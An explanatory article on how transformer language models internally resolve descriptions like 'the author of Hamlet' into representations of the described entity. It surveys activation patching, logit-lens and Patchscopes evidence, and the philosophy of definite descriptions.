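# How language models resolve descriptions such as "the author of Hamlet" into representations of the entity described

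## What it means for a model to resolve a description

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the words "The author of *Hamlet* was born in", a good one continues with "Stratford-upon-Avon". A person who had never seen that sentence could reach the same answer by combining the facts that William Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and that he came from Stratford. If the model also combines these facts, its internal activity has to represent Shakespeare at some point between processing the phrase and choosing the next word, even though his name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

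A model resolves a description when it goes internally from "the author of *Hamlet*" to something in the network that represents Shakespeare. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and anyone can look for the name in that text. When the step is internal, researchers have to search the network's numbers instead.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave the problem a notation. A fact consists of an entity, a relation and a second entity, and the relation works like a function: r1(e1) = e2. For "the author of *Hamlet*", e1 is *Hamlet*, r1 is "author of" and e2 is Shakespeare. The phrase is called a descriptive mention, or description for short. *Hamlet* is the describing entity and Shakespeare is the described entity, which papers on two-hop questions call the bridge entity because it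 joins the two facts. A second relation, r2, leads from Shakespeare to his birthplace, so the answer to a prompt about the birthplace of the author of *Hamlet* is r2(r1(e1)). Resolving the description is the first hop, and retrieving the birthplace is the second.

A relation can be treated as a function only if it gives one answer. Yang and colleagues used only facts in which the second entity is the only one that fits, or at least the best known. "The author of *Hamlet*" meets this condition, but "the author of *Good Omens*" doesn't, because Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote it together.

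### How the network processes the phrase

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that researchers in this field often use, has 28 of them. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network uses the hidden state at the final position to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

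Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the position of "in", for instance, it can bring over information from the position of "*Hamlet*". The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, transforming whatever has arrived there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. Both parts add their output to the existing vector:

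new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so information from early layers can persist to the end unless a later layer cancels it. A hidden state can therefore come to represent Shakespeare while still containing information about *Hamlet*.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so at the word "author" in "the author of *Hamlet*" the network has no information about which work is coming. The phrase-final token is the first with access to the entire description. It is part of the play's title in "the author of *Hamlet*" and part of the relation in "*Hamlet*'s author". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traced a model in which the relation token is the phrase-final one, and found signs of the described entity there by layer 5, just before the second hop seemed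 to begin. The layers also run in a fixed order, so a layer that looks up birthplaces can use only what the layers below it have produced.

Individual numbers in a network are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the hidden state that are active when a particular concept is present. If a feature is a direction, its strength is the dot product of that direction with the hidden state, which is roughly how far the state points that way. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the model's behaviour to match. They caution that finding one direction for a concept does not rule out others. A network may well have several, spread over different layers. A hidden state may also hold more features than it has numbers if their directions overlap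 slightly.

A model has to assemble even a plain name from its parts. A tokenizer may split "Shakespeare" into fragments that mean little alone, and a whole-word token such as "William" fits many people. In the early layers, attention gathers the pieces at the last token of the name, and MLP layers there add what the model learned in training to associate with the combination. These steps produce an entity representation, the pattern of hidden-state activity that stands for one particular entity and gives access to facts about it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay et al., 2026) reviews several studies that describe this early shift from word fragments to meaning, and traces part of it to single neurons it calls entity cells. A description requires another step. Combining "author" and "*Hamlet*" gives the model the idea of somebody who wrote *Hamlet*, but the model still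 has to identify that person.

### Changing a hidden state to see what follows

Even if the hidden state at "*Hamlet*" contains a representation of Shakespeare, the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with activation patching. They replace all or part of a hidden state with the corresponding values from another run and observe how the output changes.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activity at one chosen place with the saved version. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the transplanted activity carried something about the landmark that the rest of the network used. If nothing changes, the relevant information lay elsewhere,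 as *PatchLens* (2026) explains in its version for non-experts. The experimenter repeats this for other layers and positions. The choice of prompts matters a great deal, because patching only detects the difference between them. Swapping in activity from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt, and might not locate where it represents the landmark.

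A hidden state can change a model's answer about an entity without representing that entity. Suppose we run the prompt "The author of *Don Quixote* was born in", save the hidden state at the end of the title, and substitute it for the state at "*Hamlet*" in "The author of *Hamlet* was born in". If the answer changes from Stratford to Alcalá de Henares, where Cervantes was born, the transplanted state may represent Cervantes, or it may represent only the novel, with later layers retrieving the author and then the town. A more informative test takes one state from "Miguel de Cervantes" and another from "the author of *Don Quixote*", inserts each at the same layer, and compares their effects on the later layers. The choice of layer still matters, because an early insertion leaves many layers in which the model can finish resolving the description.

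The direction of the transplant also matters. Copying a state from an intact run into a disrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a disrupted state into an intact run tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the two together. Restoring only the head's output doesn't restore the answer, because the information about "Peace" is still missing, but disrupting either piece of information breaks the answer. Resolving "the author of *Hamlet*" likewise requires both the relation and the play, so an experiment that restores only one of them could easily make it look irrelevant.

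When a researcher disables one component of a network, others sometimes take over part of its work, which makes the disabled component look less important than it is. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time generally cannot establish whether a component's effect would stay the same after a change earlier in the network. In the one published circuit where they checked this directly, the effect stayed nearly the same, shifting by a median of 2.62% of its usual size.

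### Scott and "the author of *Waverley*"

A phrase can identify a person without naming them. Philosophers call a phrase of the form "the so-and-so" a definite description, and their stock example is "the author of *Waverley*", which refers to Walter Scott, who published the novel anonymously.

The logician Gottlob Frege asked how a statement of identity could be informative. "The morning star is the morning star" is trivial, but "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery, even though "the morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus. Frege answered that an expression has a reference, the thing it picks out, and a sense, the way it presents that thing. The two phrases have the same reference but different senses, and on this view so do "Scott" and "the author of *Waverley*".

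In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) sharpened the puzzle with the example of King George IV, who wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Scott was the author, but replacing the description with "Scott" would imply that the king wished to know whether Scott was Scott, which he surely did not. Russell thought Frege's notion of sense led to confusion, and instead analyzed "The author of *Waverley* was a man" as saying that exactly one entity wrote *Waverley* and that this entity was a man. No single part of the analyzed sentence corresponds to "the author of *Waverley*", so there is nothing for "Scott" to replace. The analysis also covers descriptions that fit nobody. It makes "The present King of France is bald" false, because no one entity is King of France. In the notation above, r1(e1) has no value in this case, and a model has nobody to resolve the phrase to.

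In a later lecture in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) contrasts descriptions with names. Anyone who knows English understands "the author of *Waverley*" on first hearing, because the meanings of its words fix the meaning of the whole, but has to learn whom the name "Scott" applies to. Understanding a description doesn't require knowing whom it describes. Someone who has never heard of Shakespeare can understand "the author of *Hamlet*" and still be unable to say where he came from. Likewise, a model can parse the phrase without resolving it, because resolving it depends on having learned who wrote the play.

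Frege and Russell disagree about what a description means, but they agree that "Shakespeare" and "the author of *Hamlet*" pick out one person and that swapping them usually preserves truth. Swapping can fail in contexts that philosophers call referentially opaque. For example, a report that somebody doubts whether Shakespeare was the author of *Hamlet* should not turn into a report that they doubt whether Shakespeare was Shakespeare. A good model should therefore link the description to the name while keeping the two distinct. If the hidden state for "the author of *Hamlet*" became an exact copy of the one for "Shakespeare", the model could still answer questions about his birthplace, but that state would no longer show how the text had introduced him. Russell remarked that "there is no backward road from denotations to meaning", since countless descriptions fit any one object. Likewise,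 nobody could tell from Shakespeare alone whether the text had described him as the author of *Hamlet* or of *Macbeth*.

### Three criteria for resolution

Researchers use at least three standards for how close a model's representation of a description must be to its representation of the entity before the model counts as having resolved the description. People often cite a result on one standard as if it applied to the others.

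In the weakest sense, a model resolves a description if the entity is decodable, meaning that a researcher can recover "Shakespeare" from the hidden states that the phrase produces. Researchers often test this with a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property, here the author's identity. As Barez and colleagues stress, a successful probe shows that information is present but generally gives no evidence that the network uses it. The probe may even succeed when the network hasn't connected the play to its author. If the probe's training examples include *Hamlet*, it can learn to output "Shakespeare" whenever it detects the play.

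The second criterion is whether the phrase activates the same features as the name, which is a matter of degree. A shared feature for playwrights is weak evidence, because it will probably be active for both but would also be active for "the author of *Faust*". Shared features that separate Shakespeare from Marlowe or Goethe are stronger evidence. The overlap should not be complete, because the description should also keep some features of its own.

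The third criterion requires later computation to process the phrase as it does the name. The upper layers must be able to retrieve any fact after "the author of *Hamlet*" that they can retrieve after "Shakespeare", such as a birthplace, a spouse or a century. Testing this requires interventions such as patching, or at least questions whose answers depend on the described entity. Meeting the second criterion makes the third more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since the shared features may be too weak or may not include the one that a particular lookup needs.

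An invented case shows how much the first and third can differ. A model answers "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" correctly every time. At the phrase-final token of "The author of *Hamlet* was born in", a probe trained without any *Hamlet* examples identifies Shakespeare among five hundred writers. The probe relies on a direction that the network uses only to output the word "Shakespeare". The MLP layers that supply birthplaces respond to a different direction, which the name activates but the description does not. The model completes the sentence with "Denmark". When a researcher replaces the phrase-final hidden state with the one from "William Shakespeare", the model answers "Stratford". Shakespeare was decodable from the original hidden state and the model could retrieve his birthplace, but the description did not represent him in a form that the birthplace lookup could use.

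Something close to this happens in real models. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) to teach three models of seven to eight billion parameters altered facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person. Afterwards the models could state the new facts 97–100% of the time. But they were right only about 30% of the time on questions that required combining the new fact with another, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. The unaltered models scored 51–54% on the same chains with the original facts. When Shi patched in the original model's hidden state for the new country, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from under 30% to about 55% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the second hop still worked when given a usable representation of the country. The experiment shows that the third criterion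 can fail on its own. Because Shi inserted the facts artificially, it gives little evidence of how often that criterion fails for facts a model learned in its main training, like the authorship of *Hamlet*.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that the same failure can occur in a simplified model and training set. A network can learn both single facts perfectly and still be unable to chain them, because the first hop's output representation does not align with the one the second hop needs as input.

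It would be convenient if one could skip all this and check whether the model says "Stratford". Unfortunately a correct answer proves none of the three. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may combine several routes to an answer, some of them as shallow as matching words that often occur together. A great deal of text about *Hamlet* also mentions Stratford, and a direct association between the two would give the right completion with no Shakespeare in between. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) adds a reason to take this seriously: in multi-hop questions the final answer often becomes decodable at a layer as early as the bridge entity does, or even earlier. If the model always found the author first and the town second, one would expect the opposite order. (Decoding methods can miss an entity that the network is already using, so the timing is suggestive and not conclusive.)

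A wrong answer is just as ambiguous. If the description refers to an obscure playwright instead of Shakespeare, the model might resolve it completely and then fail because it never learned where the playwright came from. Asking the same question with the playwright's name in place of the description helps to separate a failure to resolve the description from a failure in the second hop, recalling where the playwright came from. If the model also fails when given the name, the second hop alone may be at fault.

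## Reading the described entity from the end of the phrase

The easiest of the three criteria to test is whether a researcher can recover "Shakespeare" from the hidden states that "the author of *Hamlet*" produces. The obvious place to look is the last token of the phrase, the first position with access to the whole description. Most of the evidence comes from two tools. The logit lens converts a hidden state directly into scores for possible next words, while Patchscopes inserts the hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe it. In Qwen2.5-7B, Patchscopes recovers the described entity for most of the questions that the model answers correctly, but the logit lens almost never does.

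### The logit lens and the entity recall score

To predict the next token, a transformer multiplies the hidden state from its last layer by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, performs the same calculation on a hidden state from an earlier layer, as though that layer were the last. It needs no training, and it works as well as it does because each layer adds to the hidden state, so an intermediate state is often already partway to the form that the output step requires.

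Yang and colleagues used the lens to define an entity recall score. Let x be the hidden state at the phrase-final token after some layer, and let t be the first token of the described entity's name. Then

p = softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U)

entity recall score = log p(t)

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the network itself applies before computing its output. A probability is at most 1, so the score is at most 0, and a score closer to 0 means stronger recall.

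Suppose a toy model has only four tokens: "William", "Christopher", "Denmark" and "was". At the end of "the author of *Hamlet*", after some middle layer, the lens gives them scores of 2, 0, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 7.4, 1.0, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 31.2. "William" has a probability of 7.4/31.2 = 0.24, so the recall score for Shakespeare is log 0.24, or about −1.4. If the play is instead *Doctor Faustus*, which Christopher Marlowe wrote, the scores might be 1, 3, 0.5 and 1. The probability of "William" is then 0.10, and the recall score for Shakespeare is −2.3. Recall of Shakespeare is higher for *Hamlet* than for *Doctor Faustus*, as it should be, even though the top-ranked token for *Hamlet* was "Denmark".

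Yang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in LLaMA-2, a family of open models from 2023, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For each prompt they made two altered versions. An entity swap changed e1, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", and a relation swap changed r1, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They then counted how often the recall score for the original entity, here Stevie Wonder, was higher with the original description than with the altered one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

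At the best layer, recall rose in 71% of entity swaps for the 7B model, 72% for the 13B model and 78% for the 70B model. For relation swaps, the figures were 63%, 64% and 76%. Results varied widely between types of prompt. When the description identified a country by its national anthem and the prompt asked for the country's president, recall rose in 97% of entity swaps in the 7B model and 100% in the 70B model. In the 70B model, recall rose in more than 80% of entity swaps for 34 of the 52 prompt types, and in more than 80% of relation swaps for 38 of them.

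These percentages measure how often the name's score rose, not the share of descriptions that the model resolved. The score could still be very low after rising. An increase in probability from one in ten million to one in a million counts as much as an increase that makes the name the most likely one. Some of the rises are also due to chance. If recall always rose when the model resolved the description and rose half the time otherwise, 71% would mean that the model resolved 42% of the descriptions, and 78% would mean 56%.

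The relation swap is the harder test, because a mere association between a song and its singer would raise Stevie Wonder's score for both phrases and so produce no difference. But the replacement relations for novels included "a critic of", "a fan of" and "the main character of", and after the last of these a model should favour characters' names over novelists' names. A model could therefore pass with a loose association between a book and its author, plus a general preference for writers' names after "the author of".

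The score also covers only the first token of the name. For Shakespeare this would probably be "William", which he shares with Wordsworth and Faulkner.

Yang and colleagues checked that the recall score is related to naming. They used the pattern in which a comma and the name follow a description, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". They nudged the hidden state at the end of the description in the direction that raises the recall score, then looked at the 7B model's prediction after the comma. In most of the middle and late layers, the nudge made the name more likely more often than chance would predict. This doesn't show whether a higher recall score also makes the model more likely to look up facts about the person. In the 7B model, the entity-swap figure peaked at the last layer, where the lens gives the model's actual next-word prediction.

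### Patchscopes

The logit lens can find an entity only if the hidden state already points towards the word that names it. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed a more flexible approach, in which a language model translates the hidden state into text. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The author of *Hamlet* was born in", and save the hidden state at the phrase-final token after one layer, say layer 6.
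2. If a different model will do the decoding, convert the saved state into that model's format. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Run the decoding model on a second prompt that encourages it to describe things. The prompt for entities lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with a bare "x".
4. At a chosen layer, replace the hidden state of "x" with the saved one and let the model continue writing. If it writes that William Shakespeare was an English playwright, the researcher has decoded the entity.

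The logit lens is the special case of Patchscopes in which the saved state is inserted after the last layer. Inserting it earlier can show how the model builds its representation of a name. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, they first got Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

The second prompt never mentions *Hamlet*, so if the output mentions Shakespeare, something in the saved state must have led to him. But as in other patching experiments, the layers above the insertion point may have finished resolving the description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the insertion can add information. This hardly matters for many purposes, but here the added step may be the one the researcher is trying to locate.

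In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for the described entity in six models. They started with 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the described entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To filter out questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, they tested each model on versions of each question with a part missing. A model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" was probably guessing a famous name, and one that did so for "The spouse of Imagine is" was probably relying on an association between the song and the answer. They dropped the question for that model in either case, leaving between 70,000 and 75,000 questions per model.

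They then formed two groups of questions for each model. The first contained questions the model answered correctly, if it could also name the performer when asked directly. The second contained questions it got wrong even though it answered both hops correctly when asked about them separately. After sampling to balance the entity types, the groups ranged from 172 to 656 questions.

For every question, Biran and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the phrase after each layer, inserted it into each layer of the second prompt, and sampled three continuations for each insertion. They decoded the described entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and the group.

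| Model | Layers | Entity decoded when the answer was right | Entity decoded when the answer was wrong | Mean first layer, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 |

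In most of these models, the entity first became decodable in the first third of the layers, which suggests that resolution happens early. Biran and colleagues conclude that the knowledge needed for resolution must be stored in those early layers. That follows only if the saved states already contained the entity and it was not computed later, during the decoding run.

The counting rule was lenient. A 32-layer model has 32 layers to take the state from and 32 to insert it into, with three samples for each pair. That makes about 3,000 short texts per question, and a single text about John Lennon counts as a success.

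Patchscopes also misses entities that are certainly there. Biran and colleagues used it to look for the final answer at the last token of the whole prompt, on questions where the model went on to give that answer. They decoded it in only 71–86% of cases.

### Right and wrong answers

If a model needs to resolve the description in order to answer, the described entity should appear more often when the answer is right. Biran and colleagues found this in four of the six models, with differences of 1 to 15 percentage points. LLaMA 3 8B shows no difference, and Pythia 6.9B shows a slight difference in the opposite direction. The entity also tends to appear later when the answer is wrong, but again in only four of the six models, and the gap is often a fraction of a layer. Biran and colleagues suspected that late resolution causes some of the failures. The decoding figures alone would be weak evidence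 for this, but the researchers also tested it by copying late hidden states back into earlier layers.

Those were 2024 measurements, and some of the models were already dated. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, repeated the exercise with the same set of questions on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also looked more closely at the failures, asking whether the model could use the same described entity in some other two-hop question. In Qwen2.5-7B they found the entity at the end of the description:

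- in 71.2% of cases when the model answered correctly
- in 74.1% when it failed but could answer another two-hop question through the same entity
- in 46.7% when it failed every such question through that entity.

The mean first layer was 4.3, 4.7 and 5.1 respectively. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, with 63.1%, 75.2% and 48.7%. (Biran and colleagues had found 46% for correct answers in their version of Llama 3 8B, so these numbers evidently depend a good deal on tuning and sampling.)

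The 74.1% figure comes entirely from wrong answers by a model that knew both facts, yet the described entity was at least as easy to decode as when the model answered correctly. Being able to decode the entity therefore doesn't mean the model will answer correctly. Probably either a later step failed or the entity was represented too weakly to use. The drop to 46.7% suggests that other failures begin with the description.

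*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested 41 models from nine families on questions chosen to make shortcuts unlikely. Models formed a clear representation of the described entity more often on the kinds of question where they more often combined two facts successfully. Success varied greatly with the kind of entity. When it was a country, the best models combined the facts over 80% of the time.

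### Why the logit lens finds almost nothing in Qwen2.5-7B

Shi published a very different result in November 2026, using 1,302 books and other works whose authors Qwen2.5-7B can name. At the end of a sentence like "*Hamlet* was written by", the logit lens at layer 26 of 28 ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works. At the end of the description in "The person who wrote *Hamlet* died in", it ranked the author in the top ten for at most one of the 1,302 works at any layer from 8 to 26.

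This result is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues, who used the same lens at the same position in the phrase, because they measured whether the name's score rose at all. If switching from *Doctor Faustus* to *Hamlet* moved "William" from 20,000th place to 5,000th every time, Yang and colleagues would count that as a perfect result and Shi would count it as zero. The models and facts also differ, but the difference in what they counted is enough to explain the different results.

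The position in the sentence probably explains most of the gap between 78% and 0.1%. After "was written by", the next word is the author's name, so the hidden state has to come to predict that name. After "The person who wrote *Hamlet*", the next word is more likely to be "was" or "died". A model could represent Shakespeare well at this point and still rank many verbs and punctuation marks above "William". The logit lens measures how close a state is to producing a word, and the word after a description is usually not the name.

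The conflict with Patchscopes is harder to explain, because Yao and colleagues examined the same model and decoded the entity in 71.2% of correctly answered cases. They used a wider range of facts and counted a hit at any layer, whereas Shi reported each layer separately. But the counting rule explains very little of the gap. Even if the lens had found a different author at each of the 19 layers from 8 to 26, it would have found only 19 authors, or 1.5%.

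Biran and colleagues had already found that the two methods gave different results within one model. In LLaMA 2 13B, they decoded the entity from early layers, where the logit lens did not rank it among the top tokens. From later layers, decoding worked almost only when they inserted the state after the final layer, which is roughly the same as using the logit lens. They concluded that the early states encode the entity in a form that the logit lens can't decode. Alternatively, the early states may encode only the parts of the description, which the decoding run then resolves into the entity.

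Some evidence suggests that the logit lens can miss the described entity in earlier layers. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". On 25 questions about US cities that the model answered correctly, the logit lens typically ranked the state among its top five words at the city's name only from layer 22. The Jacobian lens, which accounts for the average effect of the later layers, did so from layer 7. A state belonging to a different city, used as a control, never entered the top five with either lens.

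Dallas is a rather favourable case, though. The city suggests Texas even without the words "the state containing" before it, so an early trace of Texas might come from the city alone. Writers also follow "Dallas" with ", Texas" so often that the logit lens would probably pick up the state eventually as a plausible continuation. Book titles don't call up their authors' names in the same way, which may be why the logit lens succeeds in the late layers of Gemma and fails in those of Qwen.

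There is also evidence that some of the knowledge in decoded answers comes from the decoding run itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested Patchscopes on simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, it gave the right answer 38% of the time on average. When they gave the model the original text and the question instead of the hidden states, it was right 64% of the time. High scores on such tests therefore don't require access to the model's internals.

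Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from a single hidden state, and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. This did as well as Patchscopes on about half of the tasks, so one hidden state can carry enough of the original wording for a decoder to answer from its own knowledge. They also tried decoders with factual knowledge that the model under study lacked, and the decoders often filled in those facts. In the experiments on descriptions, the model under study was also the decoder. Both runs therefore had the same knowledge of authors, and the output could not show which run had identified Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet*.

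The timing of the early hits is also suspicious. *Layer-Order Inversion* applied Patchscopes at the last token of the named entity, the equivalent of *Hamlet*, on questions that the models answered correctly. For two-hop questions in GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, the named entity first became decodable at layer 4.8 on average, the described entity at 4.4 and the final answer at 3.8. Taken literally, this would be like finding the author's birthplace before the author, and the author before the play. The result is partly noise, because states from the lowest layers often produce rambling text that can mention the right entity by accident. After the researchers filtered out such accidents, the entities tended to appear in the expected order. The filtered results are therefore more credible, and unfiltered figures for the first few layers deserve little weight.

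Sometimes there may be nothing for either tool to find. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, showed Llama 3 3B ten examples that paired an input with a two-step result, such as a film with its director's year of birth, and then gave it a new input. They ran the logit lens on cases where the model got the final answer right and also got each step right separately. The English opposite showed up clearly in the intermediate layers when the task was to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, but the director never did when the task was to go from a film to its director's year of birth. In 82% of the cases, the intermediate result either ranked first or second at some layer or never ranked in the top ten.

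Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a version of Patchscopes, which makes it less likely that the logit lens simply missed the middle step. They conclude that the model sometimes goes straight from the film to the year. Their prompts contained only titles and years, without a phrase like "the director of *Cape Fear*", so the model had no description to resolve. A prompt that spells out the relation might well make the director easier to find. Still, the experiment shows that a model can get a two-step answer right even when current tools detect no trace of the middle step.

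For Qwen2.5-7B, Shi's follow-up suggests that the entity is partly hidden from the lens and partly missing. On 758 questions of the form "The person who wrote *Hamlet* died in", the model was right 27% of the time, even though the lens almost never showed the author. Either the author was represented in a form the lens can't detect, or the model took a shortcut. Shi then replaced the layer 8 hidden state at the end of the description with the state the model produces when reading the author's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy rose to 39%, a net gain of about 90 questions, which suggests that the description had left the model in a less useful state than the name does.

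## How the relation and the named entity are combined

A description might leave a model in a less useful state than the name does, and what the network does at each word may show why. Most of the relevant experiments use questions about a single fact, and many use small models that researchers trained from scratch on invented facts, so applying their results to real descriptions takes some inference.

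### From "author" to "*Hamlet*"

At "the", the network has almost no information about the entity. At "author", it has a role, so the hidden state can represent a person who writes, and probably also a prediction that "of" comes next. The word "of" adds only that a work will follow.

The model has to combine the relation and the title at the title's last token. Attention gathers information from the title's earlier tokens there, as it does for any name, and can also bring in information from "author". This can happen over several layers, just as Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the model built its representation of "Alexander the Great" gradually.

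The MLP layers can get from "author" and "*Hamlet*" to Shakespeare in two ways. They can add whatever the model associates with the play, such as Denmark, revenge, Ophelia and Shakespeare, so that the word "author" only has to make Shakespeare stand out. Alternatively, an MLP layer can respond to the combination of "author" and "*Hamlet*" and add Shakespeare directly. In the first case, some trace of Shakespeare should be present whenever the title appears, even in "a production of *Hamlet*", while in the second it should be present only when the title follows "author".

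The state at the last token of "the author of Hamlet" should represent both the play and its author. The sentence might continue with "was born in", which requires information about Shakespeare, or with "based it on", which also requires information about the play. When a later token attends to that last token at layer 15, it reads the state at that layer. If resolving the description had erased the play by then, the model could link "it" to the play only if another token or an earlier layer had preserved that information.

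### Enrichment and extraction

Much of the later work builds on Geva, Bastings and colleagues' (2023) account of how models recall single facts, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two pretrained models, GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and GPT-J. For each, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple".

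"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" (Geva et al., 2023) blocked the last token's attention to earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. Blocking attention to the relation words, such as "is owned by", lowered that probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking attention to the entity's name lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and information about the entity afterwards.

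By that time, the representation at the entity's own token has changed a good deal. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment, and it depends mostly on the early MLP layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position lowered the share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

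The remaining step is attribute extraction, in which the fact specified by the relation is retrieved at the last token. In 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 77% in GPT-J, the correct answer was already the top-ranked token in the attention output of at least one layer, compared with 31% and 41% for MLP layers. At the entity's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so attention wasn't simply copying the most prominent word there. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions and 39% of GPT-J's, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights alone linked a token of the entity's name to the answer, so some of the knowledge may be in the attention weights.

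On this account, the early MLP layers would add Shakespeare to "*Hamlet*" among many other associations, and a later token would use "author" to extract him. But "the author of *Hamlet*" ends at "*Hamlet*", so any extraction within the phrase would have to happen there. An attention head could do this by attending to its own position, with the relation from "author" determining what it extracts. An MLP layer could also do it. Geva and colleagues tested neither possibility, since they only studied extraction at the end of whole prompts.

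### "*Hamlet*'s author"

The possessive phrase fits their account much better. The model has not yet read the relation when it reaches "*Hamlet*", but enrichment does not require it. At "author", the model can then attend to the enriched state and extract Shakespeare, just as it extracts Apple at the last token of "Beats Music is owned by".

Word order also affects where the model represents the author. In "*Hamlet*'s author", the model represents the play and the author at different positions, so a later token can attend to either one. In "the author of *Hamlet*", the final token of the phrase has to represent both.

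Some evidence shows that relation words collect information about an entity that precedes them. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined prompts such as "Fact: Mike Trout plays the sport of" and blocked attention from the earlier relation words to the athlete's name. This changed what the relation words contributed to the answer, so some information about the athlete normally moves to those words.

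Two studies of pretrained models varied the order of the entity and the relation. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the entity came at the beginning, before the relation, or later. Information about the entity reached the last token at the same layers in both cases. When the relation came first, blocking it did more damage, and across more layers. They suspect this has little to do with relations, because blocking the first token of a prompt does a lot of damage whatever that token is. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) replaced prompts that named the entity first with ones like "Tell me that the [relation] of [entity] is". The relation still took effect before the entity, but the gap was smaller. Both studies measured effects on the last token of the prompt, so neither compares how well entity-first and relation-first phrases resolve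 at their own last token.

Word order probably doesn't change how many layers a chain of relations needs. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. Both relations come before the name, so the model can't look up anyone until it reaches "Jennifer". Representations of the intermediate people appeared one after another in successively later layers, and a theorem in the paper suggests that the number of layers must grow with the number of relations.

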